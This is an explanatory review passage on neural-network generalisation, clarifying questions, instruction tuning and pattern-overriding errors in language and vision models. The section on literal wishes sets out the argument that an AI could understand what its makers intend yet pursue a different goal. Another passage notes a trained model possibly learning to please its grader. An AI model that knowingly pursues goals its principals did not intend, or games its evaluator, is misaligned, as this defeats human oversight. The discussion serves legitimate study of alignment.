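| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |

In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues investigated what gave CLIP its advantage by varying the amount of training data, its source, the use of captions and the training method. The greater diversity of CLIP's training images accounted for most of the advantage, and the other factors contributed little or nothing. CLIP's developers had already suggested that their approach does little to solve the problem of generalising to new kinds of image, and instead avoids it by using such varied training data that few kinds are really new. CLIP recognised only 88% of handwritten digits, fewer than a very simple classifier trained on such digits, and the developers found almost no similar images in its training data.

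Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in 2023 using LAION, a public image collection similar to CLIP's training data. They removed the images that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's training images do, then trained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell on some tests but remained high overall, so close matches between training and test images cannot explain most of CLIP's success.

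But the remaining data still contained many sketches and paintings that were less similar to the test images. The next year, the same group removed whole styles, leaving only natural photographs in one version of the data. CLIP models trained on that version did much worse on sketches and other renditions. The original models had needed training examples of these styles, though not near-copies of the test images.

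In 2025, Elias Kempf and colleagues varied the styles and the objects separately. A wider range of styles in training helped CLIP both with a completely new style and with familiar objects in a style it had seen only for other objects. But training on some objects in the test style could make the model worse on the remaining objects in that style than training on none. When the networks generalised successfully, they used shared representations for the same object in different styles. Diverse data therefore seem to help partly by covering more kinds of image and partly by leading a network to represent an object separately from its style.

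### Generalising across items and telling them apart

When a network represents two items similarly, it can apply what it has learned about one to the other, but it may also have more trouble telling them apart. For example, a model can transfer knowledge between two painkillers it represents similarly, but it may confuse their doses. *Bound by Semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2026) derives a mathematical trade-off between generalising from one item to another and distinguishing them.

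In the simplest case, a model treats two items as similar if they lie within a certain distance of each other and cannot compare items that are further apart. Let b be the average share of all items that lie within this distance of a given item. In the identification task, the model sees two items and a probe that is identical to one of them, and it must choose the matching item. If the other item is also within range of the probe, which happens with probability b, the model has to guess. Otherwise it chooses correctly, so its probability of success is 1 − b/2.

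In the generalisation task, the model must choose the item closer to the probe. It succeeds if exactly one item is within range, which has probability 2b(1 − b), and otherwise it chooses at random. If all regions of the space are equally crowded, its probability of success is 1/2 + b − b².

| Share of items within range (b) | Identification | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
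| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Up to b = 0.5, a wider range improves generalisation but worsens identification. Beyond that, both get worse. Identification also becomes harder with more items to choose from. At b = 0.5, the probability of success falls from 0.75 with two items to 0.47 with four and 0.20 with ten.

Nurisso and colleagues found the trade-off in a very small network and in a larger one trained on photographs of birds. The more they trained the bird network to judge how closely species are related, the worse it became at recognising individual species. They also asked three language models which of two people was born closer to a given year. Accuracy fell when that year was far from both birth years, which suggests that the models compare years reliably only within a range of about 70 to 80 years.

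This shows a limited range but not the trade-off, which nobody has yet demonstrated in large language models. The theory also treats each item as a single point, so it does not cover representations that combine separate parts, such as those of a sentence. With such representations, a network might be able to share some parts between items and use the others to keep them distinct.

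## Working out what a user means, and when to ask

Suppose somebody pastes a long email into a chatbot and writes "Make this as short as possible." They presumably want to keep everything the recipient needs to know, even though the shortest possible email is an empty one. Chatbots usually return a brief version that keeps this information, although the request doesn't mention it.

### From predicting text to acting on a request

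On a web page, "Make this as short as possible" might come before another writing tip, a complaint about long emails or an edited text. A model that has only been pretrained could continue the request in any of these ways, but only the edited text would help the user.

In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a way of training a model to follow instructions. They paid people, called labellers, to write good responses to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to predict these responses. The labellers then ranked several of the model's own responses to the same prompt. From these rankings, the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score r. The probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B is modelled as

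P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If a three-sentence version of the email scores 3 and an empty one scores −1, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the three-sentence version is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.98. In the last stage, the researchers adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier predictions. An empty email fits the words of the request, but it becomes an unlikely response because labellers would rank it low.

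Labellers preferred the responses of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The trained models also followed some instructions in languages other than English, though the additional training data contained few of them. This suggests that the additional training mostly taught the models to use what they had already learned about requests, rather than what each kind of request means.

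The training rewards responses that fit what a labeller thinks the user meant. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to infer what the writer of a prompt wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Skipping these prompts removed some cases where the best response would have been a question. Developers have changed their methods since 2022, so this may not explain how current chatbots behave.

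### A rule for asking

Let p be the probability of the most likely reading, L the cost of acting on a wrong reading and c the cost of asking. Acting on the most likely reading has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. If a question would settle the matter, asking costs c and avoids that loss. The system should therefore ask when

(1 − p)L > c.

Suppose the system's interpretation has probability p = 0.9 of being right, and asking the user carries a loss of c = 1. If a mistake carries a loss of L = 5, the expected loss from acting is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is less than the loss from asking, so the system should act. If L = 100, the expected loss from acting is 10, so it should ask. The two requests are equally ambiguous, and only the consequences of a mistake differ. In general, the system should ask when p is below 1 − c/L, which is 0.8 for L = 5 and 0.99 for L = 100.

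An overconfident system asks too rarely. If L = 100 and it estimates p as 0.995 when the correct value is 0.9, it calculates an expected loss from acting of 0.5 instead of 10. A vague question is worth less than a precise one. If a question resolves the ambiguity with probability s and otherwise provides no information, asking reduces the expected loss by s(1 − p)L. With p = 0.9 and L = 100, a question that works 5% of the time reduces the expected loss by 0.5 and isn't worth asking.

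*LHAW*, the study that removed information from the instructions for long agent tasks, describes an ideal agent in similar terms. Its cost of asking includes the interruption, the delay while the agent waits and the loss of trust if the agent asks too much. To choose which details to remove, the researchers had a language model rate how critical each detail was and how easily an agent could guess it, then calculated

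priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

Criticality corresponds to L here, and guessability to p. The study separately measured the benefits and drawbacks of asking questions and did not combine them in a single rule.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

To follow this rule, a system has to notice that a request is ambiguous and use that information. Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, found evidence that models can contain the information without using it. They tested four models with about 7 billion weights on variants of ambiguous sentences. For example, "The man saw the woman with the telescope" stays ambiguous if "binoculars" replaces "telescope", but "book" leaves only one plausible reading. When asked whether such sentences were ambiguous, the models were right 36–53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and one of them, Gemma,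 almost always answered yes.

Linear probes on two of the models did much better. From the fifth layer onwards, they distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous sentences with at least 0.9 accuracy, using the representation of the last noun or the final punctuation mark. But the test used only 142 variants of the telescope sentence. A probe could classify many of them correctly by detecting whether the last noun names something people look through, which is much easier than detecting ambiguity in general. Karamolegkou and colleagues also suspect that the models had partly memorised the original sentence, a common textbook example.

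*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared how well models recognise ambiguous questions with how they respond to them. The study used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection based on questions that people typed into a search engine. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, with an average of about 4.3 readings each. "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. But when the same models had to answer the questions, they gave a direct answer more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only for about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

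This gap is probably smaller than it looks. Without supporting passages, several models also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success on the ambiguous ones came from a tendency to call questions ambiguous whether or not they were. The instructions were to answer the question, which may have made the models less likely to ask for clarification. The models were also fairly old for a study published in May 2026, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and including Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5.

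Adding Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but it made the models ask for clarification even less often. Asking less often is wrong if the passages don't show what the user meant. A passage about the 1982 film helps a model name the actress in that film, but it isn't evidence that the user meant that film.

Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers that people find helpful and gives models little reason to express doubt. They did not test this explanation, and their results also fit the simpler possibility that the models followed the instruction to answer.

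### The trade-off between accuracy and detection

Telling a model to watch for ambiguity can make it treat clear sentences as ambiguous. *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,930 sentences with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people. Most people take "he" to be Matthew in "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", but "him" could be either man in "Matthew told Joshua that the client bored him". The table shows how different prompts changed the results.

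| Model and prompt | Ambiguous sentences detected | Clear sentences answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, question only | 22.9% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4o, invited to answer "ambiguous" | 83.4% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o, asked whether the context resolves the ambiguity | 99.6% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, question only | 3.7% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to reason step by step about ambiguity | 75.2% | 42.9% |
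| o3, invited to answer "ambiguous" | 73.2% | 41.6% |

No prompt did well in both columns, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did no better than GPT-4o. We would expect this if the prompts mainly change how confident a model must be before it answers. Suppose its estimate of p lies between 0.7 and 1 for clear sentences and between 0.5 and 0.9 for ambiguous ones. If it answers only when p is above 0.9, it detects all the ambiguous sentences but also treats many clear ones as ambiguous. If it answers whenever p is above 0.7, it accepts all the clear sentences but misses many ambiguous ones. A prompt can move this threshold, but only better estimates of p can reduce both kinds of error.

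The models do trade accuracy on clear sentences against detecting ambiguous ones, but the comparison with people exaggerates their disadvantage. People scored 78.5% on the ambiguous sentences and 76.8% on the clear ones, but they answered on a five-point scale that included "probably Matthew", while the models in the table had to choose between a name and "ambiguous". Shore and colleagues counted a "probably" answer as correct for a clear sentence and as detection for an ambiguous one, so somebody who always chose "probably" and the expected person would have scored well on both. When only "definitely" counted as correct, people scored 50.9% on the clear sentences.

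### Newer models on agent tasks and code

Newer models do ask questions when they have a tool for it, but often at the wrong times. In *LHAW*, each agent could consult a simulated user who knew the missing information. The table shows how often the agents asked at least one question.

| Model | Using online tools | Office work | Repairing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
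| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

When GPT-5.2 could ask questions, the share of tasks with online tools that it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 42% to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by the same 32 percentage points, from 39% to 71%, with fewer than half as many questions. Agents could reliably infer the missing detail in a fifth of these tasks, but GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of all attempts, so it must have asked in most of those cases too.

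The Gemini models more often asked too few questions. On software repairs, Gemini 3 Flash never asked, while GPT-5.2 raised its success rate from 69% to 91% by asking. But asking few questions is not always a fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its repair attempts and solved 79% of the tasks, more than any other model managed without the user's help.

Agents also asked fewer questions when told that interruptions were less welcome. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to answer them, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The average gain in completed steps fell from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points. The agent kept about two thirds of the benefit with less than half as many questions, so it must have dropped many of the less useful ones. An agent following the rule would do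 the same when c rises, although the instructions nearly stated the rule.

In some cases, vague wording caused more trouble than missing words. When the researchers replaced a file's name with a phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident but wrong guess. Agents could more easily notice that something was missing when the researchers deleted the name.

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle ambiguous programming requests. One request is for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. For A = 2 and B = 3, the results are 25 and 7. The researchers removed one to three necessary details from each of the benchmark's 419 tasks. They told each model to ask one question if it found an ambiguity, and otherwise to write the program. If the question was about a missing detail, the model received the answer and could ask again.

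Fang and colleagues gave each question asked in round i a value of 1/log₂(i + 1) if it targeted a missing detail and 0 otherwise. They then divided the total by the highest total possible in the same number of rounds, counting at most one question per missing detail. If a program lacks two details and the model asks an irrelevant question, then a relevant one, and then stops, its score is 0.63/(1 + 0.63) ≈ 0.39. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged only 0.30, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.12.

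Most models asked too few questions. The tasks lacked about 1.65 details on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 questions per task and GPT-5 asked 0.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many of its questions were irrelevant. When two details were missing, no model asked about both in more than 8% of tasks. GPT-5 solved 52.5% of the tasks with complete instructions and 41.1% when it had to ask for what was missing.

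Reasoning more before answering did not help models ask questions. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved slightly more of the complete tasks (50.0% instead of 48.8%) but fewer of the incomplete ones (34.3% instead of 38.2%), and its questions scored no better. Fang and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model work out the consequences of an interpretation it has already chosen. The original tasks are also public, so some models may have seen them during training and filled in missing details from memory instead of asking.

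The same version of Claude asked in most of its attempts at office work but rarely when it wrote or repaired programs. A model's tendency to ask varies with the task, so a single benchmark cannot establish it. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in both benchmarks.

### Training models to ask useful questions

Fine-tuning on examples does not necessarily teach a model when to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on conversations that included clarifying questions. Afterwards it answered questions about financial tables better, but it never asked any itself. They then used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for asking at the right time and for asking a useful question.

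The reward for timing depends on whether people had labelled the request ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. It also loses 0.3 if it asks about a clear request, but gets no bonus for answering a clear request directly. The reward for usefulness compares how probable the correct answer is with and without the user's reply:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it).

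A fixed copy of the model calculates these probabilities. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3 ≈ 1.10, and the model receives 0.3 times this amount. If the question leads to an uninformative reply, the gain is almost zero.

To answer one test question, a model had to find the amount of an "operating loss carryforward" (past losses that reduce future taxes) in a table covering 2018 and 2019. A model that had been instructed, but not trained, to ask when necessary replied "Could you provide more context?", got no useful information and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then answered correctly.

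After training, the model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Its answers scored 0.795 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, up from 0.581 before reinforcement learning. When trained without the reward for timing, it asked for clarification on only 17% of the ambiguous requests. Removing the reward for usefulness had much less effect on asking, since the model still asked about the ambiguous requests 76% of the time, but it lowered the score of the answers after asking from 0.768 to 0.700.

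At these rates, the model would still ask many unnecessary questions, because most requests in the dataset are clear. About 16% are ambiguous, so out of 1,000 requests the model would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. About 60% of its questions would be unnecessary. Li and colleagues also trained the model only once in the main experiment, and their simulated user always knew the intended meaning and cooperated.

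In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) gave each incomplete question a checklist of its missing details. During training, a model lost 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking a question that missed every item on the list. It gained 0.8 for asking about some of the items and 1 for asking about all of them. This training raised a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on incomplete questions from 33.2% to 61.5%. In a separate test, the model asked about 94% of vague tasks, up from 65%, but answered only 62.5% of clear tasks directly, down from 100%.

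These gains may be unreliable. The same language model awarded the points in training, simulated the user and marked the final answers, so the trained model may have learned to produce what that model rates highly. A second model, which Zhao and colleagues trained to correct false claims in questions, scored 99.2% on a medical exam, compared with 65.3% before training and 94.3% for Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. That score is implausible for a model of its size and suggests a problem with the marking or an overlap between training and test questions.

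A system can list the possible readings of a request and answer each one instead of asking the user which they meant. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* trained a model with 4 billion weights to do this. The reward was the proportion of valid answers that the model included when a question was ambiguous, and the proportion of its answers that were correct when the question was clear. If a user asks for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model should write one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers.

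The trained model found every valid reading of ambiguous database questions 74.1% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the same model with instructions but no training. For ambiguous questions about a passage of text, it found all the valid answers 61.0% of the time. But it also invented readings for clear questions, and only 40.7% of its answers to clear questions about a passage were correct. Listing readings saves the user a round of conversation but takes some extra time to read. It suits requests for information better than requests for action. If a user asks to send a contract to Alex and knows two people by that name, sending it to both would also send it to the wrong person.

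### The worry about literal wishes

In stories about genies, a wish comes true exactly as worded and ruins the person who made it. Some people have worried that a powerful machine would treat instructions in the same way. The argument has four premises:

1. People will give powerful machines goals in the form of instructions.
2. An instruction leaves out most of what the person cares about.
3. The machine will pursue whatever satisfies the instruction as worded.
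4. A powerful machine can find ways of satisfying the wording that destroy what the instruction left out.

An ordinary instruction could lead to disaster if it leaves things out and a machine follows it literally. Language models are evidence against the assumption that a machine will do this. A chatbot that shortens an email without deleting it takes account of a condition that nobody stated. But instructions still leave things out, and the benchmarks show that models often fill the gaps wrongly.

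The best-known source of the worry, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, makes a different argument. It imagines a device that resets time until a specified outcome happens. Its owner wants to save his mother from a burning building, so he sets it to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The device does not understand language, so it could not have misread the wish. It selects outcomes by a measurement that does not include her survival. The owner could add that condition, but there are many others, such as that she should not be badly injured. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless the device judges outcomes by everything the owner values. He later added a note saying that the essay does not claim an advanced AI would fail to understand human values.

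The reply from machine understanding is older than chatbots. In 2012 the AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be intelligent enough to know that its makers had not intended a disaster. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered in 2013 with the essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

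1. A system's goals depend on how its developers built it.
2. Knowing what the developers intended is a belief about them, and a system can have this belief without having the goal of doing what they intended.
3. Developers have to set the goals before the system is highly intelligent, so they cannot rely on its later understanding to define them.
4. A system that comes to understand the mistake has no reason to correct it unless its existing goals give it one.

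Understanding what people want is not enough to make a system safe. A con artist, for example, may understand a victim's wishes very well and use that understanding against the victim. A system that understands people may still act on their intentions, but its understanding alone doesn't explain why it would.

The success of language models reopened the dispute. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. He accepted that understanding values differs from caring about them. But he argued that researchers at the institute had expected it to be hard to specify human values in a form a machine could use, and that a model which judges outcomes well comes close to such a specification. Developers could use its judgements as a target when training other systems.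 This also weakens Bensinger's point about timing, because the judgements became available before any system was highly intelligent.

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the earlier argument. He said that the institute had always been concerned with getting human values into a system's preferences rather than its predictions. On this view, GPT-4's good answers to moral questions show that it can predict what people would approve of, which everyone expected of an advanced system. For Barnett's proposal to work, the judgements must also remain reliable when a powerful system searches for outcomes that score well, and training on them must produce a system that pursues what they measure.

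Instruction training already does something similar on a small scale. The reward model learns people's judgements, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This connects the language model's knowledge of what people want to its behaviour well enough to rule out the empty email. But Bensinger's distinction still applies, because a different goal that also scored well in training could produce the same behaviour. Benchmarks on clarification cannot settle which goal produced it. When a model recognises an ambiguity and answers anyway, its knowledge has not guided its behaviour, but this may simply be because it was instructed to answer or rewarded for sounding helpful.

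## When a familiar pattern overrides the actual input

Relying on prior experience helps a model repair unclear input, but it can also make the model misread input that is clear but unusual. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model trained on many copies of the original may still answer that Friday is a horse.

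Bayes' rule shows how a familiar pattern can override the actual input. Suppose that when someone writes something very close to a famous riddle, the probability that they mean an altered version, rather than the original with a slip in it, is only 0.001, and that the word "Monday" is 50 times as likely if they mean the altered version. The calculation used for "bank" and "fishing" then gives the altered version a posterior probability of only about 0.05. The same reasoning leads a model to read "originally form New York" correctly as "from New York", so a model that ignored its priors would be much worse at handling typing errors.

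The answer about the horse is a reasonable guess if these numbers are right, but both may be too low. A prior of 0.001 may suit web pages but be too low for a chatbot, because people like to test chatbots with altered puzzles. The factor of 50 may be too low because someone who half remembers the riddle is unlikely to replace the one word that makes it a riddle. If "Monday" were 5,000 times as likely under the altered version, the posterior for that version would be about 0.83, and the answer about the horse would be a mistake. A model can therefore go wrong because it assigns too low a prior to unusual questions or because it gives too little weight to the words in the prompt, and we can't tell which from its answer alone.

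### Altered riddles and puzzles

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 riddles, including the cowboy one, so that the obvious answer became correct. They gave both versions to nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 people.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
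| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, and 90.8% of their errors there came from looking for a trick. The drop varied a good deal between models. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest and answered 91% of all the questions correctly.

To test whether memorisation was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue the text. One model reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word. When a model had memorised more of a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version, as we would expect if the familiar answer displaces the right one.

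In the tests by Fascendini and colleagues, models looked for a trick in 82.7% of the original riddles but in only 49.7% of the altered ones. This suggests that the changed words did influence the models, though often not enough, which is a weaker finding than the paper's conclusion that models do not evaluate what a question requires. The models also had to give one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, and none used a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering.

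Classic puzzles produce similar errors. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, and they often gave the stock solution even though it no longer fitted. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested famous probability problems, including the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens a losing door and the player does better by switching to the remaining one. Several models still recommended switching in an altered version where it was wrong. Accuracy also fell by more than 20% on average when the study disguised the famous problems without changing their mathematics.

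### Common tasks and likely answers

This effect can occur even when nobody has altered a famous text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that training on next-word prediction should influence everything a language model does. They predicted that accuracy would depend on how common the task is, how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text and, to a lesser extent, how probable the input is. The table shows some of their results for GPT-4.

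| Task | What differed | Common or likely case | Rare or unlikely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into Pig Latin, a children's word game | Version of the game | 42% | 23% |
| Decoding a simple cipher | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding text in a cipher | Input | 21% | 11% |

How common a task is can affect a model's accuracy. When asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The second calculation is no harder, but the first uses the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which appears all over the internet.

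The probability of the answer can affect how a model decodes a message, even though only one decoding is correct. This can happen when the model works out the letters only approximately. Suppose its calculation favours the correct but odd sentence over a fluent wrong one by 100 to 1, while the fluent sentence is 1,000 times as common in ordinary text. The combined odds are then 10 to 1 in favour of the wrong sentence. In one test, GPT-4 decoded a remark about something that nobody had quite planned as a warning about the apocalypse. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes such errors to using a system for a different purpose from the one that shaped it.

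GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models do much better on these tasks, but the results still help in deciding where to check a model's work. A model may give a wrong answer because it looks more natural than the right one, for example when somebody asks it to copy a text with its errors intact and it corrects them.

### Sentence templates

A model can also respond to a question's familiar grammar rather than its meaning. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The two questions have the same parts of speech in the same order (adverb, verb, name, verb), a pattern the paper calls a syntactic template.

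Their main experiment used the OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights. They trained the models further on about 21,600 statements of fact, such as which country a place is in or which genre a book belongs to. Each type of fact had its own template, so the grammar of a prompt always revealed its subject area. The researchers then varied one property at a time:

- To test the effect of meaning, they kept the template but replaced words with synonyms, with antonyms or with random words of the same type.
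- To test the effect of grammar, they expressed the same meaning in a differently built sentence.
- To test the link between grammar and subject area, they used a template from another area, for example by asking about a country in the form that the training data had used for genres.

The table shows how often the largest model gave the expected answer.

| Wording | Template from the same subject area | Template from another subject area |
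|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

Antonyms reversed the meaning but barely lowered scores within the same subject area. The two smaller models still scored 90%. Random words reduced all three models' scores to between 13% and 24%, so the nonsense question about Paris is a striking but atypical example.

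Answering "France" to a garbled question about Paris is a minor fault, since a person might also assume that the writer wanted to know where Paris is. Accuracy also fell by half or more when a clearly worded prompt used a grammatical template from another subject area, which is more serious. If the model had only memorised that Paris goes with France, the template would have made no difference.

However, the experiment's design made this shortcut hard to avoid. The researchers wrote neutral statements, roughly of the form "X has an established relationship with Y", so that no word would reveal the subject area. That left grammar as the main clue to which fact a prompt was about. The experiment therefore shows that models will use such a clue when the data contain it, but not how often ordinary training produces the same reliance on grammar.

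To see how far the effect extends, Shaib and colleagues tested finished models on tasks from a public collection of instructions. One was to judge whether a short message was positive or negative. When they replaced words with synonyms, OLMo-2 7B scored 85% with templates it handled well and 48% with the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, but Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both. Antonyms lowered OLMo-2's score to 46% even with the templates it handled well, so the meaning of the words mattered far more here than in the main experiment.

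These comparisons are weak evidence of the same shortcut. The researchers sorted the templates by whether the model answered the original wording correctly, and a template that causes errors with one wording will probably cause errors with a near-identical one. They also describe the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative, because they could not confirm that either model had been trained on this collection. They tested no reasoning models, and newer systems have since replaced GPT-4o. It is unclear whether the models of 2026 rely on sentence templates in this way.

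### Pictures of familiar things with a changed detail

The clearest evidence comes from vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals and asked five leading models to count the legs. The models answered correctly 2.12% of the time. Across seven kinds of picture with one detail changed, including logos, flags and chessboards, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, though they made no mistakes on the unaltered versions. About three quarters of their answers about the altered pictures would have been right for the normal version.

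Optical illusions gave a similar result. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. The researchers drew versions in which the two circles actually differed in size. The models were right on only 23.74% of altered illusions like these, mostly because they gave the well-known answer to the original. A high score on ordinary illusions may therefore show only that a model has learned what people write about them.

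Models of 2026 still make these errors. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning switched off, on 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair is normal, and the other has an unusual number of some part, such as a car with six wheels. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the model gave the usual number. Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on altered ones. The open model Gemma 4 31B scored highest on altered pictures, at 64.6%.

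The difference between 2% and nearly 50% doesn't show how much accuracy improved in a year, because many of the changes in the newer test are larger, such as a giraffe with five heads. The newer test also let models choose from four answers, but this made little difference, since accuracy was 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves. The kind of change did matter. Removing a part, such as one of an animal's four legs, leaves nothing in the picture to contradict the expected number, and models gave that number about 65% of the time, compared with 22–36% when the researchers had added a part.

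How often a familiar pattern overrides the input also depends on the kind of picture. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 was right about only 15.1% of altered counting pictures and gave the usual answer to 84.5%, but it was right about 85.1% of altered industrial pictures. A single average would hide this difference.

The evidence suggests that when at least some models miss the fifth leg, their image-processing parts have registered it but later stages fail to use that information. Vo and colleagues trained linear probes on the image-processing parts of vision-language models, and the probes identified the number of legs with about 95% accuracy. Alzahrani and colleagues found that attention to the relevant parts of the picture was higher when two open models answered correctly, by 35% in one and 20% in the other. Artificially increasing this attention raised accuracy in 14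 open models by 3.3 percentage points on average, which solves only a small part of the problem.

Recognising the animal seems to trigger the usual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question had almost no effect, but blurring everything except the parts to count raised accuracy by 4.3 points. In the tests by Vo and colleagues, removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points. In *CounterCount*, warning the model that some pictures had been altered and telling it to count only what it saw raised accuracy by just 4.3 points.

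Further training helps mainly with what it covers. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes two small Qwen models that learned to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Their accuracy on the animals with an extra leg rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%. They improved less, and less consistently, on altered pictures of other things, so they had not learned a general habit of checking the picture before answering.

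### Adversarial examples

In all these cases, a person can easily see the change, but the model gives it too little weight. With adversarial examples, the model instead responds strongly to a change designed to be too small for people to notice. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that an image classifier could recognise a photograph correctly and then assign it to a completely different category after such a change.

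Such a change can have a large effect because an image contains many numbers. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of a photograph's 3,072 numbers by 0.5 or −0.5 and adds the results. If every number changes by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 15. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically changes by only about 0.3. A neural network is more complicated, but it often responds similarly to very small changes. This explains why a network that handles random noise well may fail on a designed change of the same size.

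The changes sometimes contain information that a network can use. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs imperceptibly so that a network put them in the wrong category, and then labelled each photograph with that category. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, such as dogs labelled "cat". Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The changes must have contained features that real cats also have, and that help to predict the label although people cannot see them. Preetum Nakkiran replied that some adversarial examples contain no such useful features, so this explanation does not cover every case.

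Adversarial examples therefore have a different cause from the error about the fifth leg. A model that miscounts the legs is relying on the fact, familiar to people, that dogs normally have four, whereas a model misled by adversarial changes may be relying on a pattern that no person would recognise as evidence. These experiments used image classifiers from the 2010s, so they illustrate the idea but do not measure how vulnerable current models are.

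### Whether people make the same errors

People also let familiar patterns override what is in front of them. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. Researchers call this error the Moses illusion. People make it less often when the wrong name has little in common with Noah.

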